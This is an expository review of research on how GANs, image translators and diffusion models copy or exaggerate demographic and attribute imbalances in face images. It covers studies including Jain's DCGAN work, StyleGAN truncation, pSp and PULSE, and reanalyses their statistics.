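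There is little sign that ProGAN amplified the gender imbalance. The p-value is 0.338 from the workers' figures and 0.09 from Azure's. Jain and colleagues call the second result significant, although it misses the usual threshold of 0.05. Maluleke and colleagues later found that a newer GAN preserved the racial proportions of its training set, so not all GANs exaggerate racial imbalance.

### Mode collapse

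Jain and colleagues attribute the missing faces to mode collapse. A mode is a peak in the distribution of the data, which for faces means a cluster of similar images. The collapse is usually partial, meaning that the generator leaves out only some clusters. In a complete collapse, which is rare, it turns every random input into the same picture.

*A Study on Generative Adversarial Networks Exacerbating Social Data Bias* (Jain, 2020), a master's thesis from the same project, attributes this partly to the order in which the two networks are optimized. In $\min_G \max_D$, the generator faces the best possible discriminator, so it has to copy the whole distribution. If the order is reversed, the generator responds to a fixed discriminator and does best by producing only the single image that discriminator scores highest. The discriminator then learns to reject that image, the generator switches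 to another, and the cycle can continue indefinitely. Real training alternates small updates to the two networks, which can behave like either order.

A generator also gets feedback only on the images it makes. If it seldom produces a certain kind of face early in training, it gets few corrections for that kind and may never learn to produce it. *Inclusive GAN* (2020) describes the same problem in the loss, which moves each generated image towards some mode of the training data but doesn't ensure that every mode has generated images near it. The paper proposes combining the GAN with a model that learns by reconstructing the training images and is therefore less likely to miss the rare ones.

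More photographs might not help. Jain cites theoretical work by Arora and colleagues showing that a generator with limited variety can score close to the best possible result against a discriminator of limited size, however large the training set.

Jain's own addition, unlike the points above, depends on the training set being lopsided. In practice, generators use the loss $-\log D(G(z))$, whose slope with respect to the discriminator's score is $-1/D(G(z))$. A discriminator trained on few faces of some kind should be worse at spotting fakes of that kind, and will give them higher scores. If it scores a fake common face at 0.2 and a fake rare face at 0.8, the slopes are 5 and 1.25 in size, so the generator gets a correction four times as strong on the common face.

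This is a hypothesis, and it explains badly drawn minority faces more directly than missing ones. A good discriminator would also counteract the bias by pushing the generator to draw more of whatever is too rare in its output, as with glasses in the earlier example. Jain's argument holds only if the discriminator is too weak for this correction to outweigh the bias.

Jain tested whether a lopsided training set makes collapse worse, using computer-drawn scenes with known proportions. Each scene contained two objects, each with one of three shapes and one of three colours, which makes 81 combinations. Jain trained three DCGANs on a set where all combinations were equally common and three on a set where some were almost nine times as common as others, then sorted 1,000 images from each GAN by hand.

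With the even set, the GANs missed few combinations, although the most frequent one still appeared almost eight times as often as the least frequent. With the uneven set, the proportions drifted much further from the training data, and the combinations that went missing had been rare in that data. The uneven set was larger (133,650 images against 80,028), so an overall shortage of images can't explain the difference.

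This is better evidence for the explanation than the faces are, since nobody had to judge an ambiguous picture. It also shows how much the results depend on chance in training. One of the three GANs trained on the uneven set never produced 45 of the 81 combinations, and over a fifth of its images showed the same one. The significance tests on the faces don't account for this, because they treat 150 images as independent draws when the images come from only three trained networks.

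Counting particular features, as Jain did, takes a lot of work, but the usual automatic scores are a poor substitute. Liu (2023), in *A Systematic Study on Quantifying Bias in GAN-Augmented Data*, tested five of them by removing classes one at a time from two standard image sets. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, three of the scores showed no loss of variety until at least six classes had been removed. On handwritten digits, another score showed no loss until only one digit was left.

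### From celebrity to professor

Before they trained their own translator, Jain and colleagues already suspected, because of a popular Snapchat filter, that starting from a photograph gives only weak protection against bias. It should give some protection, because a translator that receives a photograph of a woman would have to turn her into a man to under-represent women, while a GAN that starts from noise can simply generate fewer of them. As Jain and colleagues point out, leaving the woman's features alone seems easier. CycleGAN's other losses also favour this, since the return network has to recover the original face.

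The experiment used an off-the-shelf CycleGAN, trained for 200 epochs (passes through the data) with 16,500 CelebA faces as the source domain and 16,500 faculty faces as the target. The two sets differed in composition. Testing used 100 held-out celebrity faces from each of four groups: white, non-white, male and female. The groups could overlap, so a white woman might be in two of them.

The example translations show women with more masculine features and non-white people with lighter skin. In some, lighter skin is the only major change. The translator also added glasses and smiles and made people look much older. According to Jain, it left white men's faces largely untouched by comparison.

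Jain and colleagues showed these changes but did not count them. They state in the preprint that they use no quantitative metrics for the translators, and they label its two grids of examples as not random. The thesis adds a grid of randomly sampled translations, which makes it less likely that the pattern is an artefact of selection, but it gives no counts either. Jain also writes in the thesis that the work does not show whether the translator exaggerated the bias of the faculty photographs or only reproduced it. Jain and colleagues are less careful in the preprint's summary, where they state that translators "also amplify societal biases".

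A rough calculation shows why the pictures can't settle whether the translator amplified the faculty set's gender imbalance or only inherited it. About 58% of CelebA's faces are women, and Azure labelled 16.5% of the faculty faces as female. Suppose the celebrities in the training set had CelebA's usual mix and the translator only matched the faculty set. Of every 100 faces, 58 would be women before translation and only 16 or 17 would look like women afterward, so at least 41 of the 58 women, or about 70%, would come out looking like men. If the translator had also amplified the imbalance as strongly as DCGAN did in the workers' labels, cutting women to a third of their share in the target set, the figure would be about 90%. In either case, most of the women in the pictures would look like men. The 100 women in the test set would have been enough to tell 70% from 90% if workers had labelled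 the translations.

The calculation also weakens the case for mode collapse as the cause, because a CycleGAN that matched its target set perfectly, with no collapse, would still change most of the women. The cycle loss penalises changes to a face, but as with the tumours, that penalty doesn't reliably outweigh the pressure to match the target set.

It is less clear here than with a brain scan whether a change is a mistake. Someone who asks to see a celebrity as a professor may well expect glasses and some grey hair. Jain and colleagues treat these additions as harmless but object to the changes in gender and skin colour because those changes erase groups that already face discrimination. The translator has no basis for this distinction, because all four features are more common in one set of photographs than in the other and the loss function does not distinguish between them. Differences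 in lighting between publicity photographs and faculty headshots might also explain some of the lighter skin, but not the changes to women's features.

### Snapchat's "My Twin" filter

In May 2019, Snapchat released the filter that prompted this experiment, one of a pair that users treated as a gender swap. According to Goetz's *Swapping Gender is a Snap(chat)*, the feminine version was officially called "My Twin" and the masculine one "My Other Twin". Jain and colleagues noticed that the feminine version seemed to lighten the skin of women of colour.

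They checked this on before-and-after photographs of six white women and six women of colour. They averaged the colour of a patch across the cheeks and nose and matched it to the nearest of 66 shades on a L'Oréal skin colour chart. Five of the six women of colour came out one shade lighter and the sixth did not change. Of the white women, two came out lighter, two darker and two the same.

This evidence is suggestive but weak. If the filter had lightened seven of the twelve women regardless of skin colour, there would still have been about a one in eight chance that at least five of the seven were women of colour. A one-shade difference could also come from a change in lighting between two photographs. Jain and colleagues acknowledge this, but doubt that lighting would affect one group so consistently and the other at random.

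Even a much larger sample would not show that a GAN was responsible. Snapchat had not disclosed how the filter worked or what data it used, and Jain and colleagues say only that it presumably relied on a GAN. Their sources for this include an article in the magazine Paper and a blog post, *Fun with Snapchat's Gender Swapping Filter* (2019), whose author calls it "not a serious exercise in reverse-engineering". They suggest that Snapchat may have trained a translator on its own users' photographs, in which white women would be the largest group. But the company could equally have added a separate step that brightens or smooths skin, which would involve no learned bias.

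## Face generators: whether racial proportions are copied or exaggerated

Many tools that edit or translate face photographs generate the result with a StyleGAN that someone else trained. pSp and PULSE both do this. PULSE turns a low-resolution face into a sharp one by searching for a StyleGAN face that matches it when shrunk. In *Improving the Fairness of Deep Generative Models without Retraining*, Tan, Shen and Zhou (2020) shrank faces to 32 × 32 pixels, ran them through PULSE, and used a classifier to label each face's race before and after. The label changed for 76.4% of Black faces, 34.3% of Asian faces and 0.5% of white faces.

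PULSE could make such errors even if StyleGAN had copied its training proportions exactly. Many sharp faces fit the same 32 × 32 image, and if most of the faces StyleGAN generates are white, most of the candidates will be too. Exaggerating the imbalance would make the problem worse. Jain and colleagues found strong exaggeration in DCGAN, but studies of the StyleGAN family have produced conflicting results on whether it exaggerates at all.

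### Training sets with known proportions

Maluleke and colleagues built three training sets of 12,000 images each from FairFace, a collection of 108,501 face photographs with labels for seven racial groups. One set was 80% Black and 20% white, one was evenly split, and one was 20% Black and 80% white. They trained StyleGAN2-ADA, a version of StyleGAN adapted to small datasets, on each set. They also tested a StyleGAN trained on FFHQ, a set of 70,000 Flickr photographs that developers of face generators often use.

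Paid online workers labelled 1,000 generated faces from each model as Black, white, neither, or impossible to tell. They also labelled 1,000 real FFHQ photographs, 69% as white, 4% as Black and 27% as neither. These labels record perceived race. On real FairFace photographs, they agreed with the dataset's own labels 76% of the time. The table gives Black faces as a share of all faces the workers labelled Black or white.

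| Training set | Black share in training | Black share in output, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace, mostly white | 20% | 20.7% ± 3.1 |
| FairFace, even | 50% | 51.3% ± 3.7 |
| FairFace, mostly Black | 80% | 78.4% ± 3.1 |
| FFHQ | about 5.5% | 5.7% ± 1.7 |

Each racial group's share of the training data falls inside the interval for its share of the output, so Maluleke and colleagues concluded that the generators preserve the racial make-up of their data. The intervals are narrow enough to rule out a collapse in non-white faces like DCGAN's, or even a halving like ProGAN's, but too wide to rule out a change of one or two percentage points.

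The count also leaves out many faces. In Maluleke and colleagues' breakdown of 3,000 faces from the three FairFace generators, workers labeled about a third as neither Black nor white, although the training sets contained only faces that FairFace lists as one or the other. Workers could not tell the race of roughly 15%, and most of those were among the worst-looking images. If one group's faces are unreadable more often than the other's, the shares in the table are slightly off.

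### Truncation

The table describes faces sampled at StyleGAN's full range. In practice, people who use StyleGAN often apply truncation, a setting that gives up variety for better-looking images. StyleGAN first turns its random numbers into a style code $w$. Truncation moves that code towards the average code $\bar{w}$ before the generator draws the face:

$$w' = \bar{w} + \gamma\,(w - \bar{w})$$

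Truncation has no effect at $\gamma = 1$, and at $\gamma = 0$ it makes every face the same average face. It doesn't change the network's weights, so it needs no retraining.

For the model trained on FFHQ, the share of Black faces in the output fell from 4% without truncation to 0% at $\gamma = 0.5$. To test more truncation levels, Maluleke and colleagues trained a race classifier and ran it on 10,000 generated faces at each of 11 levels. Its labels matched the workers' on 84% of a test sample, though it tended to put white faces in the "neither" group. Truncation increased the share of whichever group was in the majority, which was white faces for the FFHQ model and Black faces for the model trained on 80% Black faces.

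A simplified calculation shows why rare groups disappear so fast. Methods for editing StyleGAN faces often assume that a flat boundary in the space of codes separates faces with an attribute from faces without it. Suppose the codes are normally distributed, and the boundary for a group lies $t$ standard deviations from the average. The group's share is then $1 - \Phi(t)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Truncation shrinks the spread of the codes by a factor of $\gamma$ but leaves the boundary in place, so the share becomes $1 - \Phi(t/\gamma)$. For a group with a 4% share, $t$ is 1.75, and at $\gamma = 0.5$ the share falls to about 0.02%. A 20% share falls to 4.6%. A group that makes up exactly half the faces stays at half, which fits Maluleke and colleagues' advice that a balanced training set reduces the problem.

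Users still have a reason to truncate, because truncated faces tend to look more realistic. When workers had to pick which of two FFHQ-style faces was more likely to be fake, they chose the untruncated image over the one truncated to 0.5 in 58.7% of comparisons.

Training pulls the faces produced by pSp, an image translator, towards the average code, as truncation does. This could affect rare groups in the same way, but Maluleke and colleagues tested only randomly sampled faces.

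### A study that found exaggeration

Tan and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from a StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ. They generated 10,000 faces, labelled them with off-the-shelf classifiers, and measured how far each attribute was from an even split. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the uniform distribution. For an attribute that a share $p$ of the faces have, it is

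$$\mathrm{KL} = p \ln(2p) + (1-p)\ln\big(2(1-p)\big)$$

The imbalance measure is zero when half the faces have the attribute and $\ln 2$, or 0.693, when all or none do. The researchers found a larger imbalance in the generated faces than in FFHQ for every attribute they tested, so they concluded that GAN training amplifies bias.

KL values are hard to read as amounts of bias, so the last two columns below give the proportions found by solving the formula for $p$, assuming natural logarithms. Because the formula gives the same value for 36% and 64%, the rows for white and smiling faces also assume that those faces are the majority in both sets.

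| Attribute | KL, FFHQ | KL, generated | Implied share, FFHQ | Implied share, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.576 | 0.603 | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| Asian | 0.279 | 0.319 | 14.5% | 12.4% |
| White | 0.042 | 0.057 | 64% | 67% |
| Eyeglasses | 0.191 | 0.246 | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Smiling | 0.002 | 0.040 | 53% | 64% |

The share of Black faces fell by 0.7 percentage points. That is small beside the 11-point change in smiling, although the two look similar in KL units, because the measure is much steeper near 0% than near 50%. For a group this rare, however, 0.7 points is more than a quarter of its faces. (With base-2 logarithms, the shares would be 8.6% and 7.9%, which is the same fall in points but only about 9% of the group.)

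Tan and colleagues also write that the bias becomes much more severe for combinations of attributes, but most of that increase comes from adding together the biases for each attribute. When two attributes are independent, the KL value for the pair is the sum of the separate values. For Black faces, the KL value for race and age together rose from 0.610 to 0.662. That increase of 0.052 is the sum of the separate increases for race (0.027) and age (0.025).

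### Whether the two studies conflict

The architecture can't explain much of the difference, since StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN2-ADA are closely related and both studies include a model trained on FFHQ. The choice of attribute can't explain much of it either, because both studies counted Black faces.

Sample size explains more of the difference between the two studies' findings. Maluleke and colleagues used 1,000 labelled faces, so their interval for FFHQ extends 1.7 percentage points in each direction, and they could easily have missed a fall of 0.7 points. Tan and colleagues generated ten times as many faces, which puts the sampling error on a 1.8% share at about a quarter of a point. The other racial shifts they found, of about two points, would also fit inside most of Maluleke and colleagues' intervals.

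Truncation would shift the figures in the observed direction, but it is an unlikely cause. Tan and colleagues describe sampling directly from the GAN's original distribution. In the simplified model above, no single truncation level would produce both changes, since the fall in Black faces would need a level of about 0.93 and the change in smiling would need about 0.2.

Classifier error is harder to rule out as the cause of the apparent amplification. Tan and colleagues' race classifier was trained on a different set of photographs and apparently labeled 2.5% of the faces in FFHQ as Black, while human workers labeled 4% as Black. If the classifier missed slightly more Black faces among generated images than among photographs, the results would show an amplification that had not happened. Correcting for this would require measuring the classifier's mistakes on both kinds of image.

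The two papers' numbers are therefore compatible, although their conclusions conflict. Without truncation, StyleGAN2 seems to copy racial proportions to within two or three percentage points. It may also lose some of the rarest faces. If a group makes up only a few percent of the data, a loss too small for Maluleke and colleagues to detect could still be a substantial part of that group.

### Attributes that come in degrees

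Zhang and colleagues studied many more attributes in 2025. They trained BigGAN, a large GAN from 2018, on CelebA, and diffusion models on both CelebA and DeepFashion, a collection of clothing photographs. They did not use guidance, a setting that pushes images towards a requested label, because they expected it to reduce variety and so add its own bias.

The researchers generated 10,000 images from each model. They ran the same classifier on these images and on real photographs held back from training, and defined the bias shift as the difference between the racial proportions measured in the two sets. Using one classifier for both sets cancels its errors, provided it makes the same errors on real and generated images.

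The shifts were mostly small. On CelebA, the large diffusion model's average shift was as low as 0.71 percentage points for one group of attributes, which includes eyeglasses, baldness and being male. For another group, which includes smiling, looking young and having an oval face, it was 3.25 points. The averages for clothes were 0.98 and 4.73 points.

The attributes that shifted most are ones that come in degrees. A classifier gives each image a score and answers "yes" above some cut-off $t$. If the scores of generated images are all higher than those of real ones by a small amount $\delta$, the share of "yes" answers changes by

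$$\int_{t-\delta}^{t} f(x)\,dx$$

where $f(x)$ describes how common each score is among real images. Hardly anyone is halfway to wearing glasses, so few scores lie near that cut-off and a small change moves few faces across it. Plenty of people are halfway to a smile. Zhang and colleagues sorted the attributes by how many scores lie near the cut-off, so the larger average in the second group partly follows from how they formed it. It does not show that the models learned to draw smiles less accurately than glasses.

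This may be why the share of smiling faces changed so much in Tan and colleagues' results. It does not explain why the share with eyeglasses fell from 20.1% to 16.5%. The 2025 study gives no figure for race because CelebA has no race labels. The same problem would affect such a figure wherever people disagree about how to classify a face. Maluleke and colleagues limited their counts to Black and white faces because annotators confused those two labels least.

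Zhang and colleagues' averages don't show the direction of a shift or how much it affects a minority. A shift of 0.71 percentage points hardly matters for an attribute that half the faces have, but it could remove a third of the faces with an attribute that only 2% have.

### GANs compared with diffusion models

Zhang and colleagues found that BigGAN shifted more than the large diffusion model, even though the two models' images scored about the same for quality. The researchers suggest mode collapse as the reason.

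An earlier comparison found the opposite. In *Analyzing Bias in Diffusion-based Face Generation Models*, Perera and Patel (2023) trained GANs and diffusion models on sets of 300 to 10,000 FairFace photographs, half of Black faces and half of white faces. StyleGAN2-ADA, the GAN, stayed close to an even racial split at every size. The diffusion models generated too many white faces, especially with 5,000 and 10,000 training images. Another diffusion model was trained on all 28,760 of FairFace's Black and white faces, 57% of which were white, and 66% of the faces it generated were white.

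The test was easier for the GANs because Perera and Patel trained them only on balanced sets, which had no racial majority to exaggerate. Even so, the GANs trained on age-balanced sets produced too few people aged 11 to 20 or over 60, regardless of the number of training images. With only 300 or 700 images, they also produced an uneven split between men and women.

The diffusion models in Perera and Patel's study were also poor. When trained on 10,000 racially balanced images, the diffusion model had a Fréchet inception distance (FID, a common quality score for which lower is better) of 97 for white faces and 89 for Black faces, against 18 and 17 for the GAN. Zhang and colleagues trained on about 160,000 CelebA images, and their small diffusion model had shifts similar to BigGAN's. They tried two ways of sampling from the diffusion model and chose the one with smaller shifts, which somewhat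 favored diffusion in the comparison. How well a model has learned its data probably matters more here than whether it is a GAN.

Sampling settings can change a diffusion model's proportions as much as truncation changes a GAN's. In *How I Met Your Bias*, researchers asked Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, for portraits of lawyers. Increasing the number of denoising steps, with the model's weights unchanged, raised the share of men from 94.9% to 98.7% and so cut the share of women by about three quarters. In smaller models with known training data, weak guidance reduced the bias below the level in the data, and strong guidance raised it above that level.

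Guidance is the closer counterpart to truncation, as Maluleke and colleagues had suspected. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, describe it as aiming for a distribution

$$p_w(x \mid y) \propto p(x)\,p(y \mid x)^w$$

where $y$ is the requested label and $w$ is the strength of the guidance. Suppose the model's estimate that a face is smiling is 0.9 for every smiling woman and 0.8 for every smiling man. Each unit of guidance then multiplies the ratio of women to men by 0.9/0.8. If ordinary conditioning at $w = 1$ gives equal numbers, raising $w$ to 5 gives 62% women.

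In a diffusion model trained on CelebA, the share of women varied by 20.6 points across guidance strengths for smiling faces and by 39.2 points for blond ones. Part of this variation is legitimate, because the range starts at $w = 0$, where the request has no effect. Blond people in CelebA are mostly women, so the share of women should rise once the model starts generating blond hair. Kim and colleagues' test of FLUX.2, a text-to-image model, gives a cleaner figure because it starts at a strength of 1. Across 33 occupations, the share of women varied by an average of 15.9 points between strengths of 1 and 5.

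### Faces that a discriminator scores as less real

Maluleke and colleagues also ranked 3,000 generated faces for quality by having workers choose which face in each of 54,000 pairs was more likely to be fake. On a summary score where higher means more convincing, white faces rose from 0.585 to 0.620 as their share of the training set rose from 20% to 80%. Black faces scored 0.489 at both shares. Some of the gap is not due to GANs, because workers also favoured the white face in 55.2% of comparisons between real photographs. The workers may have been biased, or the photographs of Black people may have been of lower quality.

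In *Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator*, Grissom, Lei and colleagues (2024) looked for bias in the discriminator rather than the generator. They had the discriminator of a StyleGAN3 trained on FFHQ score every photograph in that dataset for realness, so every image was a real photograph it had trained on. Of the 100 highest-scoring faces, 74% were white and none were Black, according to labels from 300 raters. Black faces were the largest group among the 100 lowest-scoring faces.

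The shortage of Black faces in FFHQ shouldn't have this effect by itself. If the generator has copied the proportions of the training data, an ideal discriminator gives a rare group and a common group the same score of 0.5.

Grissom and colleagues found other patterns that frequency does not explain. Scores rose steadily with an image's brightness, though very bright images are unusual in FFHQ. Reddish images also scored high, and many of the top 100 faces had pink hair, which is rare in the dataset.

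Grissom and colleagues then scored 1,043 faces from Google Image Search, labeled by race, gender and hair length. White men with short hair scored highest, and Black men with long hair scored lowest. Scores for women varied much less, although Black women with long hair scored below those with short hair. This also fits poorly with the idea that the discriminator gives typical faces higher scores, because earlier research found that StyleGAN's most typical face is a white woman's. Skin tone, brightness and race are closely related in such photographs, so the regressions can't fully separate their effects.

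Grissom and colleagues argue that a biased discriminator will produce a biased generator, but they did not count the generator's faces by race. Maluleke and colleagues did so for StyleGAN2-ADA, whose discriminator has essentially the same design, and found no large shift in racial proportions. Both can be true because a generator learns from how the discriminator's score changes when the generated image changes slightly. A fixed gap in scores between two groups doesn't show the generator how to change its images, but a score that rises steadily with brightness would lead it to make each face a little lighter without changing how many people of each race it generates.

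In a translator, that reward would apply to the skin of the person in the input photograph, even if the source and target sets had the same racial mix. Grissom and colleagues examined one trained discriminator and no translators, so whether this happens is unknown. Training a translator on two sets with matching racial proportions and measuring skin tone before and after translation could test it.

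## Glasses and hats lost when faces are sharpened or drawn from sketches

An image translator can drop features that are plainly visible in its input. Tanjim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Debiasing Image-to-Image Translation Models*, found this in pSp, which puts an encoder in front of a frozen StyleGAN. pSp often removed people's glasses and hats, and gave some bald people hair, both when sharpening low-resolution photographs (super-resolution) and when turning sketches into photographs.

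The training photographs came from CelebA-HQ, a high-resolution version of CelebA. An attribute classifier labeled each attribute in real photographs and in those sharpened by pSp. The table gives the classifier's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the classifier detects most of the faces that have the attribute, with few false detections.

| Attribute | Share of images | F1, real photographs | F1, pSp's outputs |
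|---|---|---|---|
| Bald | 2.37% | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Wearing a hat | 3.57% | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| Eyeglasses | 4.89% | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Blond hair | 17.09% | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Black hair | 21.97% | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Male | 36.86% | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Smiling | 46.97% | 0.93 | 0.91 |

An F1 score of 0.10 implies only about one in twenty of the faces with glasses kept them, if the classifier rarely detected glasses that weren't there. If glasses were as common in the test faces as in the training faces, the share with glasses fell from about 5% of the inputs to under 1% of the outputs, so pSp amplified the imbalance.

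Baldness is the rarest attribute in the table but survived far better than hats or glasses, so rarity can't be the whole explanation. Baldness may survive better because a bald scalp looks like other skin, which appears in every training image, while hats and glasses have shapes and textures of their own. Tanjim and colleagues also ran the classifier on the inputs and conclude that these contained enough information for pSp to reproduce the attributes, so missing information doesn't explain the losses.

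### Why the fault lies in the encoder

Tanjim and colleagues trained only pSp's encoder on CelebA-HQ. The generator, a StyleGAN2, had already been trained on FFHQ, which has good coverage of glasses and hats, and they kept it frozen throughout. When they later trained the encoder differently, the same generator produced glasses on most of the faces that should have had them. The generator could already draw glasses, but the original encoder rarely gave it a code for them.

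Training does little to make the encoder preserve glasses, because its losses are averaged over all the training images and an encoder that omits glasses still does well on 95 faces out of 100. Tanjim and colleagues suggest that the codes for rare faces end up close to the codes for common ones, so the generator can't distinguish them. Richardson and colleagues' extra term, which pulls every code towards the average, would also bring these codes closer together, but nobody has tested its effect on glasses separately.

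It is therefore misleading to call the GAN biased against glasses here. The encoder was trained without a discriminator, so neither mode collapse nor pressure to match a target set can explain the loss. The closest parallel is Cohen and colleagues' L1 network, which also had no discriminator and lost tumours when its training set contained none. Someone who checked StyleGAN2's random samples would find plenty of glasses and might wrongly conclude that pSp preserves them. Retraining StyleGAN2 on more balanced photographs would not help.

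### Ninety-nine shoes to each bag

Tanjim and colleagues also tested pix2pix, which has no frozen part and trains with a discriminator. They trained it to turn outlines into pictures, using 4,950 paired examples of shoes and 50 of bags. The outline of a shoe is always filled in, and pix2pix tended to fill the gap between a bag and its strap as well. When trained on a second dataset with 99 cats for every dog, it gave the dogs cat-like fur.

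The problem occurred even though every training outline was paired with its true picture. Pairing mostly protected against mismatched tumour shares in Cohen and colleagues' experiment, but a FLAIR scan shows where the tumour is, whereas an outline doesn't show the texture of fur, so the model has to supply it from what it has learned.

Image quality scores were not consistently worse for rare classes. The FID, for which lower is better, was worse for the rare class in one pair (242 for dogs, 64 for cats) but worse for the common class in the other (234 for shoes, 202 for bags). Some classes may be harder to draw, and FID is unreliable on test sets this small.

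### Rebalancing as a remedy

To repair the translators, Tanjim and colleagues changed the training in three steps.

1. They balanced the batches of images used for each training update, repeating the rare images so that faces with and without glasses appeared equally often. They also shifted, stretched and flipped images to add variety.
2. They added a contrastive loss, which pulls together the codes of images with the same label and pushes apart the codes of images with different labels.
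3. They added an auxiliary classifier, which checks the generated face and penalises the translator if the attribute is missing or wrongly present.

The contrastive loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_s = -\sum_i \frac{1}{|P(i)|} \sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_p / \tau)}{\sum_{x \neq i} \exp(z_i \cdot z_x / \tau)}$$

where $z_i$ is the code for image $i$, scaled to length 1, $P(i)$ is the set of other images in the batch with the same label, and $\tau$ is a constant. The loss is small when $z_i$ points in nearly the same direction as the codes in $P(i)$ and away from the rest. A small extra network then converts these codes into ones that suit the generator. The full training loss adds the two new terms to the translator's original loss $\mathcal{L}_o$:

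$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_o + \lambda_s \mathcal{L}_s + \lambda_c \mathcal{L}_c$$

The next table shows how strongly a classifier recognised the attribute, from 0 to 100, in outputs for people who had it. Training used a different classifier, so a high score is less likely to mean that the translator had merely learned to fool one network.

| Task and attribute | Untreated | Balanced batches | Balanced + contrastive | Balanced + classifier | All three |
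|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpening, glasses | 15.3 | 90.0 | 91.6 | 92.4 | 92.9 |
| Sharpening, bald | 63.9 | 88.9 | 90.4 | 90.1 | 91.6 |
| Sharpening, hat | 23.2 | 60.7 | 62.0 | 78.3 | 80.8 |
| Sketch, glasses | 30.3 | 92.7 | 93.3 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| Sketch, bald | 46.9 | 85.3 | 81.0 | 86.8 | 89.1 |
| Sketch, hat | 15.6 | 32.4 | 50.5 | 78.6 | 79.5 |

Balanced batches produced nearly all the improvement for glasses. Hats also needed the auxiliary classifier, especially in sketches, where balancing alone raised the score only from 16 to 32. The contrastive loss is the paper's main new idea, but it added at most 2.5 points once the other two steps were in place. Tanjim and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores, so some of those small gains could be due to chance.

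In sharpening, the remedy left the score for faces without glasses near 98.5. In sketches, it nearly doubled the score for bald people but lowered the score for everyone else from 98.3 to 95.5. Since fewer than 3% of the people in CelebA-HQ are bald, the average over the dataset's natural mix would fall from 97.1 to 95.4, and an engineer who looked only at that average would keep the untreated model. Standard measures of image similarity would not reveal the problem either, since the average pixel error for sharpened faces was 0.06 both before treatment and after all three steps.

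The method also requires someone to know which attribute is at risk and to label it. Tanjim and colleagues corrected for one attribute at a time, and in their example of a bald person with glasses, correcting for baldness did not restore the glasses. Treating combinations as separate classes would quickly become impractical, since ten yes-or-no attributes make 1,024 combinations.

Rebalancing also can't add combinations that are missing from the photographs. In an example from *Controlling biases and diversity in diverse image-to-image translation* (2019), the faces without makeup were mostly white men and the faces with makeup were white women, so a translator meant to add makeup could also change the person's gender. Repeating those photographs would not produce a man wearing makeup. The paper instead adds a constraint that discourages unwanted changes to the face.

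### The Face Depixelizer

Glasses were visible in Tanjim and colleagues' inputs, but a more heavily blurred photograph may fit many different faces. Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020), in *PULSE*, enlarged images from 16 × 16 pixels to 1,024 × 1,024, so that each input pixel became 4,096 output pixels. PULSE searches for a StyleGAN code $z$ that satisfies

$$\|DS(G(z)) - I_{LR}\| \leq \epsilon$$

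where $DS$ shrinks an image and $I_{LR}$ is the low-resolution input. The search starts at a random code and adjusts it 100 times, which takes about five seconds. It stays on the surface of a sphere, close to where StyleGAN's usual codes lie, because codes from elsewhere often produce unrealistic faces. Different starting points can lead to visibly different people who all shrink to the same input, and the formula has no term that favours the real one.

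In June 2020, the programmer Denis Malimonov's Face Depixelizer made PULSE easy to use online. A Twitter user posted the white man's face that the tool produced from a pixelated but recognisable photograph of Barack Obama. Pictures of the actress Lucy Liu and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez also came out as white women, according to VICE's *This Image of a White Barack Obama Is AI's Racial Bias Problem*. Malimonov told VICE that the tool only guesses what a person should look like, and PULSE's developers said it makes "faces of imaginary people".

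Researchers disagreed about why PULSE turned a pixelated Obama white. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, blamed biased data, though he later acknowledged other causes. Deborah Raji, who studies the accountability of AI systems, objected that the developers had not tested for the problem. The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can't)* (2020) reports that the artist Mario Klingemann suspected PULSE's search was at fault. He got more non-white faces from the same pixelated image by using the same StyleGAN with different starting points.

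Menon and colleagues then added a section on bias to their paper. Neither changing the radius of the sphere nor trying many random starts made an apparent difference. They also checked how often PULSE found a face, of any race, that matched the input when shrunk. It succeeded in 79.2% of attempts for Black faces, 83.4% for white faces and 87% to 90% for the other groups, which doesn't explain why so many outputs were white. The remaining explanation was StyleGAN, which generates mostly white faces. But Menon and colleagues give no figures for the random starts, and Klingemann showed only a few pictures, so it's unclear whether the search also contributed.

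### Why the likeliest answer favours the majority

Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, showed that the rule for choosing among possible images can amplify an imbalance even when the model knows the true proportions. Suppose 80% of a set of animals are dogs and 20% are cats, and the images are so blurred that any one cat is only twice as likely as any one dog to produce even the most cat-like input $y$. By Bayes' rule,

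$$\Pr(\text{dog} \mid y) \geq \frac{0.8 \times 1}{0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 2} = \frac{2}{3}$$

A method that always picks the likelier animal will therefore return a dog for every input, and cats will disappear from the output.

Jalal and colleagues propose posterior sampling, which picks an answer at random according to its probability given the input. For the most cat-like input, it would return a dog two times in three and a cat one time in three. It would be right for $(2/3)^2 + (1/3)^2$, or 56%, of such inputs, while always answering "dog" would be right for 67%.

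They compared this method with PULSE on 125 cat images and 500 dog images, each shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels. Both methods used the same StyleGAN2, trained on a dataset that was 20% cats. The last two columns are calculated from the error counts.

| Method | Cats turned into dogs | Dogs turned into cats | Total errors | Cats in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 101 of 125 | 10 of 500 | 111 | 5.4% |
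| Posterior sampling | 70 of 125 | 59 of 500 | 129 | 18.2% |

PULSE made fewer errors in total than posterior sampling, but it cut the share of cats from 20% to about 5%, while posterior sampling nearly preserved it. When Jalal and colleagues reversed the proportions, PULSE turned 123 of 125 dogs into cats and only one of 500 cats into a dog, so the earlier loss of cats wasn't caused by cats being harder to draw. Both methods used the same generator, so the difference must come from how they searched it, which supports Klingemann's suspicion. However, PULSE doesn't explicitly calculate the most likely image, so the Bayes example illustrates its behaviour but doesn't fully explain it.

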